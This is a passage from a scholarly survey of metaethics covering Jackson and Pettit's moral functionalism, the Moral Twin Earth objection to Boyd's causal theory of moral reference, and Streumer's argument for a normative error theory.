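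Jackson and Pettit define all the moral terms at once by their connections with one another, using a method that David Lewis published in 1970, building on work by Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap. Defining each term separately by its connections with the others would be circular. If "blameworthy" were defined in terms of wrongness and "wrong" in terms of blame, a person who understood neither word would learn nothing from the definitions. Defining the terms together avoids this problem, much as a pair of equations can determine two unknown numbers. Neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 4 determines x by itself, but together they imply that x is 7 and y is 3.

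Suppose folk morality contained only three principles and two moral terms, "wrong" and "blameworthy".

1. Torturing someone for fun is wrong.
2. An act is blameworthy if and only if it is wrong and the person who does it knows what they are doing.
3. People who believe that an act is wrong tend to avoid it.

To form the theory's Ramsey sentence, we replace "wrong" with the variable X and "blameworthy" with the variable Y, and add that some properties fit:

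∃X∃Y[torturing someone for fun has X, and an act has Y if and only if it has X and the person who does it knows what they are doing, and people who believe that an act has X tend to avoid it]

∃X and ∃Y mean "there is a property X" and "there is a property Y". The sentence contains no moral words, only words such as "torturing", "knows" and "avoid", which we already understand. The functionalist can now define both terms. An act is wrong if and only if there are properties X and Y that fit the bracketed conditions and the act has X. An act is blameworthy if and only if there are such properties and the act has Y.

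One pair of properties that fits is lowering total happiness (X) and knowingly lowering total happiness (Y). Torturing someone for fun lowers total happiness if the victim's suffering outweighs the torturer's enjoyment. Y was chosen to fit principle 2. Principle 3 holds if people are usually somewhat reluctant to do what they think will lower total happiness. If this pair fills the places of X and Y, wrongness is the property of lowering total happiness.

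On this view, "wrong" means the same as the description of the role and refers to the property that fills it. So "wrong" does not mean "lowers total happiness", even if that is the property that fills the role. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, quotes Jackson as saying that we can know a priori, without investigating the world, that an act is right if and only if it has whatever property plays the rightness role. We have to find out which property that is. Jackson can therefore be an analytic naturalist and still agree with Moore that no short natural predicate is synonymous with "right".

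Because the definition contains no moral words, two acts alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally, so moral functionalism would explain supervenience. But it doesn't rule out Moore's view of goodness as quickly as Jackson and Pettit suggest. They say that their definitions leave no properties that only ethical terms can capture. A definition by role, however, can refer to a property without revealing anything about its nature, as "the subject of *Principia Ethica*" does with goodness. If Moore's simple property existed and stood in the right relations to torture, blame and avoidance, it could fill a place in the Ramsey sentence. Jackson and Pettit allow that the natural sciences might not recognise the properties that fill these places. They reject Moore's property on other grounds, including that we have no reason to think anything has it.

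### Mature folk morality

People's actual moral opinions are partly inconsistent. Jackson and Pettit mention the trolley problem, where a person's first reactions to different versions of the case often conflict. No properties can satisfy inconsistent principles, so applying the method to an inconsistent theory yields an error theory, as Robinson points out.

Jackson therefore applies it to what he calls mature folk morality, the network of principles that people would hold after enough debate and critical reflection. He takes John Rawls's account of moral reasoning as one model of how people might reach it. On that account, we compare our general principles with our judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems less compelling, until the two agree. Nobody has finished this process, so we can't yet write down the Ramsey sentence that defines "right".

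This helps Jackson answer Moore's open question argument. Yablo describes the reply in *Red, Bitter, Best*, his critical notice of Jackson's book. Someone may see that keeping a promise has a certain descriptive property and still wonder whether it is right. Jackson says such questions are bound to seem open now, while people are still working out what the rightness role is. If they still seemed open after that work was finished, he thinks we could dismiss the appearance of openness as a leftover from the idea that "right" is mysteriously attached to a Platonic form.

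Yablo objects that people's moral opinions could develop badly. Future moralists might rely on misleading analogies or give in to self-interest, and we don't use "right" to mean whatever such people would call right. At most we would defer to people who had thought carefully, reasonably and with due concern for everyone. But "reasonable" is an evaluative word too, so Jackson must either leave it unanalysed or define it by its role in a mature theory of reasonableness. That theory is the one we would reach by developing our present ideas about reasonableness in the most reasonable way, so the definition would be circular.

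He could try to describe the process in neutral terms, for example as debate that continues until nobody changes their mind. A cult that expelled its dissenters could satisfy that description. More careful descriptions may exclude the cult, but we would judge them by whether the resulting opinions seemed reasonable to us.

Robinson thinks that, even if everyone reflected well, mature folk morality might not determine what people mean now. An author who writes in her preface that some of the book's claims are surely false is still committed to each claim, and she can't excuse a particular mistake by saying that she always meant to tell the truth. Likewise, a person who expects her moral opinions to improve may still mean by "wrong" what her present opinions imply. Jackson himself says that people settle moral debates by appealing to principles they currently share, such as that one shouldn't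 betray a friend. Robinson finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that a future theory fixes what the debates are about.

There may also be no single mature folk morality. Jackson hopes and believes that people's opinions would converge. If they wouldn't, he says, we should read his definitions as relative to a moral community, meaning a group whose members' opinions would converge. In 2023, Jackson and Pettit accepted that several mature moralities might remain, and that some apparent moral disagreements would then be merely verbal. Robinson adds that nobody could now tell which disagreements those were, because nobody knows which community they or their opponents would end up in.

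Jackson's evidence for convergence is that people bother to argue about morality, which he thinks commits them to thinking that reflection can resolve their disagreements. Yablo replies that they need only hope for agreement. Someone may look for a lost ring all afternoon without expecting to find it.

### Terms that can trade places

Michael Smith raised a different problem in *The Moral Problem* (1994), using colours as his model. On a colour wheel, red lies between purple and orange, and orange lies between red and yellow. If we replace every colour word with a variable, both descriptions become "lies between two others", which is true of every colour on the wheel. The descriptions relate the colours to one another but don't determine which one is red. Smith argued that a network of moral principles might face the same permutation problem, because moral terms are also closely interconnected.

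Suppose our principles were that right acts tend to have good results, that wrong acts tend to have bad results, that no act is both right and wrong, and that no result is both good and bad. We can satisfy the resulting Ramsey sentence with natural properties by taking rightness to be helping people, wrongness to be harming them, good results to be pleasant ones and bad results to be painful ones. But we can also satisfy it by swapping the properties in each pair, so that rightness is harming people, wrongness is helping them, good results are painful and bad results are pleasant. The first principle then becomes "Acts that harm people tend to have painful results", which is also true. The other three remain true as well, so the principles don't determine whether harming people is right or wrong. Similarly, we can work out from the equations x + y = 10 and xy = 21 that the two numbers are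 3 and 7, but not which of them is x.

The functionalist replies by using input and output clauses. In the theory about torture and blame, principle 1 requires torture for fun to have the property that fills the place of "wrong", so helping people can't fill it. Principle 3 also distinguishes wrong from right, because people tend to avoid what they believe is wrong.

This reply's success depends on how many input clauses contain no moral words except the one they help define. Many familiar principles use words like "cruel" or "betray", and a functionalist who followed Jackson's policy of counting doubtful words as normative would have to replace these too. "Cruelty is wrong" would then become "Whatever has U has X", which gives little information about either property. Output clauses can't supply the missing information, since people also tend to avoid acts that they consider rude, cowardly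 or unlucky. The functionalist therefore needs many principles like the one about torture that are specific enough to distinguish "wrong" from similar terms. Folk morality probably contains some, but outside extreme cases they tend to be hedged with "usually" or "typically", which are hard to spell out without using moral words again.

Brandom imagines using the method for every vocabulary at once, including the language of physics. Only logical words would remain, and the Ramsey sentence would describe a pure structure that might fit almost anything. Jackson and Pettit don't need to go that far, because they assume that non-moral words already have meanings. Brandom also asks why any set of properties that satisfies the Ramsey sentence should count as a set of *moral* properties, a question that remains even if the non-moral words keep their meanings.

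### Several solutions, or none

The permutation problem arises when the same properties fit the roles of moral terms in more than one order. Entirely different properties may also fit those roles. Williamson points out that Jackson's version of the method assumes that exactly one sequence of properties satisfies folk morality. He objects that if folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that some sequence satisfies it, several may do so.

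The three principles about torture and blame are so weak that they are satisfied even if X is the property of being torture for fun, which would make lying and theft permissible. We can rule this out with a fourth principle, that lying is usually wrong. Lowering total happiness still fits, if most lies do more harm than good. But so does going against somebody's will, since victims of torture don't agree to it and most people don't want others to lie to them. Most people are also somewhat reluctant to do things to others against their will. We complete this second pair by letting Y be the property of knowingly going against somebody's will.

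The two candidates for wrongness apply to different acts. A surgeon who secretly kills one unwilling patient and uses his organs to save five others may raise total happiness, but he goes against the patient's will. Two people who willingly fight a duel to the death probably lower total happiness but go against nobody's will. Adding a fifth principle, that the surgeon acts wrongly, would rule out the first candidate, though utilitarians would deny that competent speakers have to accept it. The table shows which candidates still fit as the network grows. The last row adds a much stronger version of principle 3.

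| Principles in the network | Being torture for fun | Lowering total happiness | Going against somebody's will |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | fits | fits | fits |
| Add "Lying is usually wrong" | doesn't fit | fits | fits |
| Add "The surgeon acts wrongly" | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | fits |
| Add "Anyone who believes an act is wrong wants not to do it" | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |

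Even the third row doesn't guarantee a unique solution. The property of either lowering total happiness or going against somebody's will also satisfies all five principles at that stage. If wrongness is that property, the willing duellists act wrongly as well as the surgeon.

If several sets satisfy the network, the consequences depend on the form of the definition. In Jackson's version, the Ramsey sentence requires a unique set, so with four principles it would be false and nothing would be wrong, even though several properties fit. Jackson and Pettit's 2023 definition has no uniqueness requirement, so it counts an act as wrong if it has the relevant property in *any* set that satisfies the network. This avoids the error theory but can produce contradictions. Suppose we add the term "permissible" and the principle that an act is permissible if and only if it is not wrong. The surgeon's act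 is permissible if wrongness is lowering total happiness, but wrong if wrongness is going against somebody's will. By the 2023 definition it is therefore both, although the network implies that no act can be.

The last row raises the opposite problem. A person can believe that an act lowers total happiness, or goes against somebody's will, and not care. Jackson and Pettit consider a similar principle for "right", on which believing that an act has the property entails wanting somebody to do it. They say a philosopher could accept moral functionalism, insist on this principle and conclude that nothing is right, because no property satisfies it. So moral functionalism is a form of cognitivism but doesn't by itself imply success theory. In their earlier paper *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation*, they similarly hold that moral evaluations express beliefs, while allowing that these beliefs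 may be "massively mistaken".

On this method, an error theory makes a conceptual claim that certain principles belong to the network and an ontological claim that the network's Ramsey sentence is false. Verdicts about particular acts can't make that sentence false by themselves unless they conflict, since some long descriptive predicate will fit any consistent set of them. An error theorist therefore has to show that other clauses make it false. Two such clauses would be Mackie's idea that perceiving a value would automatically motivate people and Joyce's claim that everyone has a reason to avoid wrongdoing, whatever they want. Joyce's clause would qualify only if "reason" keeps its ordinary meaning and isn't also replaced by a variable.

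### Near-satisfaction

Jackson and Pettit think it is enough for properties to "near enough" fill the roles in the network. They compare this with physicists' decision to drop the requirement that atoms be indivisible. Lewis made a similar point about imperfect deservers of a name. If the principle in the last row is too demanding, the functionalist can likewise weaken it to say that people who believe an act is wrong usually want to avoid it.

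They think Mackie himself assumed that some properties came near enough, which would explain the second half of his book. Berker's subjectivist reading explains that half more simply, but also supports their view that someone can give up the demanding principle and go on talking about morality.

Jackson and Pettit expect some property to come near enough because moral language is useful. People who live together have to settle conflicting claims, and describing conflicts in moral terms helps them do so. Jackson and Pettit find it hard to believe that this is an accident. They conclude that moral words probably pick out properties that people can identify, reason about and be moved by, and that make things go better when people promote them.

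The argument gives some reason to think that moral talk tracks something, but the islanders' talk of tapu may also have been useful. Suppose they avoided corpses as tapu, and this protected them from disease. The corpses' infectiousness would then help explain why the word was useful, but we wouldn't conclude that "tapu" meant roughly "infectious", since that leaves out the ritual pollution. An error theorist can make the same objection to an account of wrongness that leaves out its authority over people who don't care.

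Relaxing the demanding principles also makes Williamson's problem worse. Without the last principle in the table, going against somebody's will fits again. If a candidate may also fail one of the remaining principles, lowering total happiness fits too, because only the principle about the surgeon excluded it. The functionalist could weight some principles more heavily, but people who disagree about the surgeon will probably disagree about the weights.

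Jackson and Pettit are willing to accept "a degree of indeterminacy". If lowering total happiness and going against somebody's will were the only properties that fit the role of "wrong" closely enough, torturing people for fun would be wrong on either account, while there might be no fact about whether the surgeon acted wrongly. That would be enough to refute the error theorist, but it would be much less help in judging the surgeon. Yablo makes a related point about Jackson's cognitivism. He thinks that if many properties fit a word like "reasonable" equally well and people still can't settle the cases they argue about, the non-cognitivist was more or less right about the larger question.

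## Same role, different extension: the Moral Twin Earth test

Jackson and Pettit use ordinary moral opinion to select the property that "wrong" refers to, but several properties may fit. Richard Boyd instead holds that a word like "good" refers to the natural property that causally shapes how people use it, whatever they believe about that property. The best-known objection to this theory is a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. McPherson, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, counts it and Moore's open question argument as the two most influential challenges of their kind.

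### How "good" could refer as "water" does

People referred to H2O long before anyone knew what water was made of, because H2O was what they drank, washed in and taught their children to call "water". In 1988 Boyd proposed that a term refers to a kind when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind (quoted in Horgan and Timmons 1996, *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*). His examples of such mechanisms include roughly reliable ways of recognising easy cases, the passing on of roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts. He says the kind regulates the use of the term when these mechanisms are in place.

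Suppose the property of satisfying human needs regulates the use of "good". People see what famine does, warn their children and listen to those with more experience, and their use of "good" gradually comes to fit what satisfies human needs. "Good" then refers to that property even when the speaker thinks goodness is obedience to God. Two people with very different moral theories can therefore contradict each other, as two physicists with different theories of the electron can. Moore's question can also stay open, because a competent speaker needn't know what regulates the word.

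Horgan and Timmons reconstruct the theory as claiming that exactly one natural property regulates people's use of each moral term, and that the term refers to that property in every possible world. They combine this with David Brink's view that moral properties are functional properties, whose nature we would discover by reflecting ideally well on all our beliefs. They admit that neither Boyd nor Brink is as explicit as one might like, so their target is partly their own reconstruction.

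### The two planets

Moral Twin Earth is modeled on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a different substance, XYZ. Visitors from Earth at first suppose that "water" means the same there, but after testing the liquid they report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ. An Earthling who says "Water contains hydrogen" and a Twin Earthling who says "Water contains no hydrogen" can therefore both be right.

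In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described Moral Twin Earth, a planet that differs from ours in its morals. Its inhabitants speak what sounds like English and use "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to evaluate actions, people and institutions, to deliberate, and to praise and blame one another, just as we do. But different properties regulate their use of these words. Horgan and Timmons suppose that on Earth the regulating properties are the ones that some consequentialist theory describes, on which the rightness of an act depends on its results. On Moral Twin Earth they are the ones that some deontological theory describes, on which some duties hold even when breaking them would have better results.

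Suppose lowering total happiness regulates the use of "wrong" on Earth, and going against somebody's will regulates it on Moral Twin Earth. People on both planets hear about the surgeon who secretly killed one unwilling patient to save five others. An Earthling says "That wasn't wrong", and a Twin Earthling replies "Yes, it was". If Boyd's theory is correct, the Earthling has said that the killing did not lower total happiness, and the Twin Earthling has said that it went against somebody's will. Both may be right, and they have nothing to argue about. Horgan and Timmons think this description is plainly mistaken. They think that if the two peoples met, each would translate the other's moral words into its own and debate whether the surgeon acted wrongly.

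1. "Wrong" does the same job on both planets, but different natural properties regulate its use.
2. If the regulating property fixes what "wrong" refers to, then the Earthling and the Twin Earthling are not contradicting each other about the surgeon.
3. They are contradicting each other.
4. So the regulating property does not fix what "wrong" refers to.

Whichever side is right, the case shows that a moral word's practical role doesn't determine which acts people apply it to. A visitor who learned only that the Twin Earthlings use "wrong" to blame people and to decide what to do couldn't predict their verdict on the surgeon. Boyd's theory implies that the two planets' words have different extensions despite sharing this role. Horgan and Timmons hold that the words have the same meaning and the same extension, so people on at least one planet keep misapplying theirs.

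Two words can share a practical role without sharing a meaning, as "kosher" and "halal" do. A rabbi who says a wine is kosher doesn't contradict an imam who says it isn't halal. A defender of Boyd can say that "wrong" on Earth and "wrong" on Twin Earth are related in the same way. Horgan and Timmons have to reply that "wrong" isn't tied to a particular code. Someone who grants that the wine is kosher and not halal can still wonder whether to drink it, but we seem to use "wrong" to answer that further question.

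A naturalist might also suggest that both groups are tracking the same property, but one does so badly. Horgan and Timmons rule this out in their 1996 paper, which replaces the Twin Earthlings with Martians. They stipulate that humans and Martians would reach different moral theories even after ideal reflection, and that neither group's words respond to the property the other's theory describes. They call it chauvinistic to build one group's moral standards into the meaning of moral words.

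They also think something similar probably happens on Earth. Putnam described his disagreement with a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick. The colleague thought that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible and that even the public school system was wrong. If no amount of reflection would have led the two men to agree, different properties may regulate their moral words. Boyd's theory would then imply that the two men weren't really disagreeing about welfare.

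Replacing causation with some other link between words and properties may not help. *Shifty morals* considers the theory that a word refers to whatever makes as many of a community's claims true as possible. On that theory, "permissible" would refer to one property among Kantians and another among utilitarians.

### Disagreeing without contradicting

The third step of the argument depends on an inference from disagreement to contradiction. In 1952, R. M. Hare reasoned similarly about a missionary and cannibals who apply "good" to very different people. Because they disagree, he argued, they must mean the same thing by "good", and he concluded that the word's meaning lies in the attitude it expresses. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) reject the inference in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. They think people can genuinely disagree while meaning different things,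 because they may be disagreeing about how to use a word.

Suppose a town bans motor vehicles from a riverside path, and two councillors argue about whether electric bicycles are motor vehicles. One counts anything with a motor, and the other counts only what needs a licence. Each says something true in her own sense, but their argument still matters because it affects who may use the path. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling may be doing something similar. People blame and punish acts they call "wrong", so both have reason to care which acts the word is used for.

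In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe tested whether ordinary people make the inference. They adapted a 2011 study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, in which a man named Dylan stabs a random passer-by to test a new knife. One speaker, an American student, calls this wrong, and another calls it permissible. When the second speaker was also an American student, participants tended to agree that at least one of the two had to be mistaken. Their answers were near the midpoint of the scale when the second speaker came from a warrior culture in the Amazon, and they tended to disagree when the second speaker was an extraterrestrial with a radically different psychology.

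In Khoo and Knobe's first experiment, 248 people recruited online each read one of three such conversations. Some were asked whether at least one speaker had to be incorrect, and others whether the speakers disagreed. Across their experiments, Khoo and Knobe found cases in which people tend to say that the speakers disagree but that neither has to be mistaken. They compare such conversations to one in which Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally answers "No, let's get a beer". Cody and Sally disagree about what to do, although neither has said anything that could be false.

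This is evidence against the third step, but it isn't decisive, because the extraterrestrial has an alien psychology, while a Twin Earthling's mind is much like ours. In the blog post *Moral Twin Earth*, Park (2018) reports a more direct test. He simplified the thought experiment and asked people whether the Earthling and the Twin Earthling were talking about the same thing when they used moral terms.

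| Group | Participants | Same thing | Different things | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people in the United States | 116 | 28% | 70% | 2% |
| Lay people in Singapore | 102 | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Philosophers with PhDs | 53 | 40% | 41% | 19% |

Most lay people gave the answer that Boyd's theory predicts, and the philosophers split almost evenly. Park's report had not gone through peer review, and he was still trying to replicate the results. He also asked what the words refer to, whereas Horgan and Timmons argue from the impression that the two peoples disagree. Khoo and Knobe's results suggest that someone could answer "different things" and still have that impression.

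If the planets disagree without contradicting each other, the naturalist can keep Boyd's account of reference but loses much of what made it attractive. Boyd and Brink wanted moral facts to be objective, so that when two societies disagree about the surgeon, at least one of them is mistaken. On this reply both may be right, and the meaning of "wrong" gives no reason to favour either. This is the moral relativism that Horgan and Timmons refer to in their paper's title.

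### Are judgements about an invented language evidence?

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that people have the impression Horgan and Timmons describe but denies that it is evidence about meaning. Putnam asks us to apply our own word "water" to an unfamiliar liquid, which perhaps anyone who knows the word can do, whereas Horgan and Timmons ask us to compare a word of ours with a word in a language that nobody speaks. Dowell argues that our answers would be evidence only if knowing how to use "right" included knowing which similarities of use give words in different languages the same meaning. We don't expect this kind of knowledge of people who use the word "elm". Children learn moral words early, and to meet this requirement they would need a field linguist's skill at translating unknown languages.

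Horgan and Timmons treat such impressions as fallible evidence, like a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical. This comparison supports Dowell's objection more than their argument, since we trust native speakers about their own language but not about one they have never heard. But her objection doesn't apply to the dispute between Putnam and Nozick. Both spoke English, so we can think that they disagreed about welfare without translating an invented language.

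Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, removes the second speaker. You wake in hospital after a spaceship crash, and nobody knows which planet you come from. It seems to you that pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley would be wrong. A nurse then tells you that investigators have traced your ship to C-Earth, where aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, and she supposes that the crash has scrambled your moral judgement. It would be strange if tracing your ship could settle whether it is right to push him, even though testing a liquid can settle whether it is water. The question uses your own word "right", so it is the kind that Dowell contrasts with Horgan and Timmons's.

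Dowell has a broader argument that would also count against Sinhababu's case. She doubts that competent speakers have a rule for applying a word in every imaginable situation. A blind child may recognise water by taste and feel, while a child who lives by the sea may recognise it by sight, yet the two can talk to each other about water. Dowell thinks a theory of meaning has to explain how people communicate and coordinate, and that verdicts about imaginary planets are little help in explaining this. She offers naturalists Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning, on which even our verdicts about Putnam's planet carry no weight.

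A naturalist who accepts this can no longer cite Putnam's Twin Earth as support for a causal theory of "water", let alone of "good", and has to show that the theory explains how people communicate. This loss may be smaller than it looks, because *A dose of reality for moral twin earth* (Wisdom 2021) presents evidence that competent English speakers don't all treat natural-kind terms as the standard account of "water" implies they should.

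### Letting the role fix the property

Other philosophers accept that speakers on the two planets contradict each other, and revise the theory of reference to explain how. Ralph Wedgwood proposes, roughly, that a word like "ought" gets its reference from its role in practical reasoning. Someone who judges that she ought to visit her mother is committed to planning to visit her, and "ought" refers to whatever makes it correct to reason in this way. Since the two planets' words share that role, they share a reference, and speakers on at least one planet are mistaken about the surgeon.

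The word "correct" is a difficulty for a naturalist because it is itself normative. Suppose a way of reasoning is correct if it helps people get what they want. If the Twin Earthlings want different things from us, their word would again refer to a different property. The standard of correctness has to be the same for everybody, whatever they want, and an error theorist will say that nothing natural could supply such a standard.

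*The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023) discusses a version that seems friendlier to naturalists, in which the two planets' regulating *properties* fill the same role. Perhaps acting on either property helps a society live in peace, and this shared role explains why the two peoples disagree. The paper argues that the problem then returns in a new form. We can see how it might by imagining a third planet whose people blame and deliberate with "wrong" as we do, but where the regulating property does nothing for peace. They too seem to disagree with us about the surgeon.

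Moral Twin Earth may be less of a problem for analytic naturalists, since they define "wrong" by its place in a network of principles rather than by its causes. Elliott and Isserow argue in *Moral Kombat* that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for this view. If people on both planets accept the same network, their words mean the same thing, whatever causally regulates their use. But Horgan and Timmons think the principles everybody must accept to share the concept are too thin to pick out one property, which is the problem of multiple candidates again.

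### Properties that attract reference

Suppose a child learns "green" from grass and leaves. These samples also have the property of being either green and seen before 2050 or blue and not seen before then. Her lessons fit both properties equally well, yet nobody thinks she might be referring to the second. One explanation is that some properties, called reference magnets, are easier to refer to than others. Mark van Roojen and others have used this idea to answer Horgan and Timmons. If one moral property is a strong enough magnet, "wrong" refers to it on both planets, even though the two peoples use the word differently. "Water" can still refer to different things on the two planets if H2O and XYZ are equally strong magnets and each planet contains only one of them.

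A naturalist who takes this view has to say what makes one property the magnet. Being green is plainly simpler than its odd rival, but lowering total happiness and going against somebody's will both look like fairly ordinary properties, and neither is close to basic physics. If the magnet is whichever property matters more morally, the naturalist has to explain what mattering consists in. The view also weakens our hopes of moral knowledge. On Boyd's theory, the regulating property tends to make what people say about it more accurate, whereas a word might refer to a magnet even if its users would never find out what the magnet was, however well they reflected.

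### Rival oughts

Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, asks what would follow if there were many properties like the one that "ought" ascribes. He starts from Justin Clarke-Doane's comparison with mathematics. Some philosophers think that for every coherent conception of sets there are objects that fit it, so two conflicting set theories can both be true of different objects. Clarke-Doane imagines that ethics is like this. Besides what we ought to do, there is what we *ought\** to do, and the two can diverge. Clarke-Doane argues that if I ought to lie and ought\* not to, I may know every normative fact and still not know whether to lie.

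Eklund thinks the existence of rival properties isn't enough to establish Clarke-Doane's conclusion. Suppose that what one *ought+* to do is everything one ought to do, except helping someone across the street on a Thursday. If we ever ought to do that, ought+ is a different property from ought, but its existence troubles nobody. Nor does anyone dispute that some possible acts maximise happiness and that some conform to certain maxims. The existence of both properties gives me no reason to stop asking what I ought to do. For Clarke-Doane's conclusion to follow, the rivals have to be on a par with ought in some way that ought+ isn't, and Eklund's task is to say what way that could be.

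Moral Twin Earth suggests that a rival has the same role in somebody's deliberation. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) imagines a visitor to the planet who has both its inhabitants' normative knowledge and our own. She knows that killing the patient isn't wrong in our sense but is wrong in theirs, and she has to decide which fact to act on. Asking which she *ought* to act on doesn't help, because "ought" belongs to one vocabulary or the other and may simply favour the answer given in that vocabulary.

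If practical role fixes reference, as Wedgwood holds, two concepts with the same role can't differ in extension, and the visitor's problem never arises. Naturalists who keep Boyd's theory by accepting that speakers on both planets speak truly are much more vulnerable to it, since they have already granted that the rival properties exist and that each regulates a working moral vocabulary. Eklund doesn't think non-naturalists are safe either. He suspects that such rivals exist on any reasonable view of what there is, and that a simple non-natural property of rightness might have one too.

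## From coextension to error theory: Streumer's argument

Bart Streumer agrees with Jackson that wrongness would have to be a descriptive property, but thinks that no descriptive property could be wrongness. He concludes that nothing is wrong. In *Unbelievable Errors*, Streumer (2017) extends this conclusion to every normative judgement, including judgements about what people have reason to do or believe. His main argument has three premises.

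1. If there are normative properties, they are descriptive properties.
2. If normative properties were descriptive, it would be possible to say which descriptive properties they are.
3. It is not possible to say this.
4. So there are no normative properties.

If the argument works, normative properties are impossible, like round squares, because they would have to be both descriptive and not descriptive. Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, compares the argument to one of Kant's antinomies, in which a thesis and its opposite both seem provable.

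### Two arguments for reduction

To support the claim that normative properties would be descriptive, Streumer applies Jackson's derivation to every normative predicate, including "is a reason to believe" as well as "wrong". If two people have the same evidence and match in every other descriptive respect, either both have a reason to believe that it is raining or neither does. So this predicate too has a long descriptive counterpart, and by Jackson's principle about coextensive predicates, the two predicates ascribe the same property.

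His other argument doesn't need the long predicate. Suppose a simple theory such as utilitarianism is correct. "Right" is then coextensive with "maximises happiness", and by the same principle rightness is a descriptive property. Now suppose a more complicated theory is correct instead. Different acts would then be right, but Streumer thinks this can't change what kind of property rightness is. So rightness is descriptive whichever theory is correct.

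Streumer says that this argument doesn't rely on supervenience, but *Can Streumer Simply Avoid Supervenience?* contends that the argument fails without it. If supervenience is false, utilitarianism might be correct in one world and incorrect in a descriptively identical one, and then "right" and "maximises happiness" would not match in every possible case.

Stratton-Lake denies that the nature of rightness is independent of which acts are right. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore argued that being right just is producing the best outcome. If he had been correct, any theory on which an act can be right without producing the best outcome would have been false. Moore soon gave up this definition, but Stratton-Lake thinks it was legitimate to argue this way. If so, we can't assume that rightness would still be descriptive if utilitarianism were false.

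### Why no descriptive property will do

Suppose a naturalist says that wrongness is the property of failing to maximise happiness. Something has to make the word "wrong" ascribe that property rather than another. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) describes two main proposals about what does this. One, like Boyd's, appeals to what causes people to use the word as they do. The other, like Jackson's, appeals to how people would use the word after considering all the relevant descriptive information.

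Both proposals face the problem of Moral Twin Earth. In Streumer's example, Susan's community uses "wrong" for acts that fail to maximise happiness, and Fred's uses it for acts that violate Kant's categorical imperative. If neither community would change its use after considering all the information, both proposals imply that Susan and Fred can make conflicting judgements that are both true. The second proposal also implies that once Susan has considered all the information, she can't be mistaken about what is wrong. But we tend to think that anyone can be mistaken about what is wrong, and that when two people disagree about it, at least one of them is mistaken.

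The naturalist might reply that only the judgements of people who have reflected *properly* count. But "properly" is normative too, and saying which descriptive property it ascribes raises the same question again, much as Yablo argued about Jackson's use of "reasonable". In this endless series, each answer depends on the next, so nothing settles what "wrong" ascribes. Other endless series are harmless. If grass is green, then it is true that grass is green, and true that this is true, and so on, but each claim follows from the one before.

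Jackson could reply that a property needs only to match our beliefs about wrongness closely enough to count as wrongness. Streumer thinks that properties which let conflicting judgements both be true don't match them closely enough, and that calling one of these properties "wrongness" would change the subject.

### Must we be able to say which property it is?

Streumer defines a descriptive property as one that a descriptive predicate can ascribe, which gives some support to the premise that we could say which property wrongness is. If wrongness is such a property, some descriptive predicate can ascribe it, and somebody could use that predicate. By "could" Streumer means logical possibility, so it doesn't matter that human beings would never finish an infinite list.

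But saying which property wrongness is might mean two things. In the driving example, the person who writes out all sixteen predicates without any moral concepts has written down the one that matches "wrong". If writing it down is enough, it is possible to say which property wrongness is, and the argument fails. If she must also have grounds for choosing that predicate over the other fifteen, Streumer's denial that this is possible is more plausible, but it is unclear why a naturalist has to accept that it would be possible. Two words might ascribe the same property even if nobody could have grounds for saying that they do.

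The argument is better if it doesn't require anyone to be able to say what makes "wrong" ascribe a particular descriptive property. If "wrong" ascribes such a property, something must make it ascribe that one, and Streumer's objections are meant to show that nothing could. The argument therefore depends on whether he has considered every candidate. For example, a naturalist who believes in reference magnets will say that the property itself makes "wrong" ascribe it, whatever people would say after reflection.

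### Non-cognitivism and a recent concession

Even if there are no normative properties, it doesn't follow that normative judgements are false. Non-cognitivists also deny that such properties exist, but they conclude that normative judgements don't ascribe any. Streumer therefore has to rule out non-cognitivism too. His main objection, which Evers examines in *Streumer on non-cognitivism and reductivism about normative judgement*, is that non-cognitivists can't explain why, when two people make conflicting normative judgements, at most one of them is correct.

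Many expressivists try to account for it with quasi-realism, the view that calling a judgement true just expresses the same attitude as making the judgement. Suppose Fred disapproves of lying and Susan tolerates it. Anyone who called both judgements true would have to disapprove of lying and tolerate it at once. On one version, saying that we might be mistaken about lying expresses approval of being willing to revise our attitudes in the light of new information.

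In his 2025 paper, Streumer argues that if these moves work for expressivists, naturalists can make them too. A crude naturalist might say that "wrong" ascribes the property of being something the speaker disapproves of, so that Fred and Susan both speak truly. Streumer changes "the speaker" to "whoever is assessing the judgement". When Fred assesses the two judgements, their truth depends on whether Fred disapproves of lying, so he counts his own judgement as true and Susan's as false. Susan does the reverse, so neither of them can count both judgements as true.

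Streumer doesn't withdraw his error theory in the paper. He allows that non-naturalists may draw the opposite conclusion, that quasi-realist moves must be flawed if they can rescue even a crude relativist theory. But if the moves do work, the naturalist can answer the problem of Fred and Susan, which was a large part of the case against identifying wrongness with a descriptive property.

### A route back to non-naturalism

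Anyone who accepts Streumer's case against reduction but rejects his case for it can believe in irreducible normative properties. Stratton-Lake, a non-naturalist, takes this position. He notes that Streumer doesn't argue that such properties would be queer, so the argument gives no other reason to reject them.

Stratton-Lake offers a Moorean reply to Jackson's principle, arguing that if it leads to the conclusion that rape is not wrong, it is more sensible to give up the principle. Jackson himself called necessary coextension a strong but not conclusive reason to identify two properties. Moberger (2019), in *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*, argues that naturalists, and even some nihilists, should reject the principle too.

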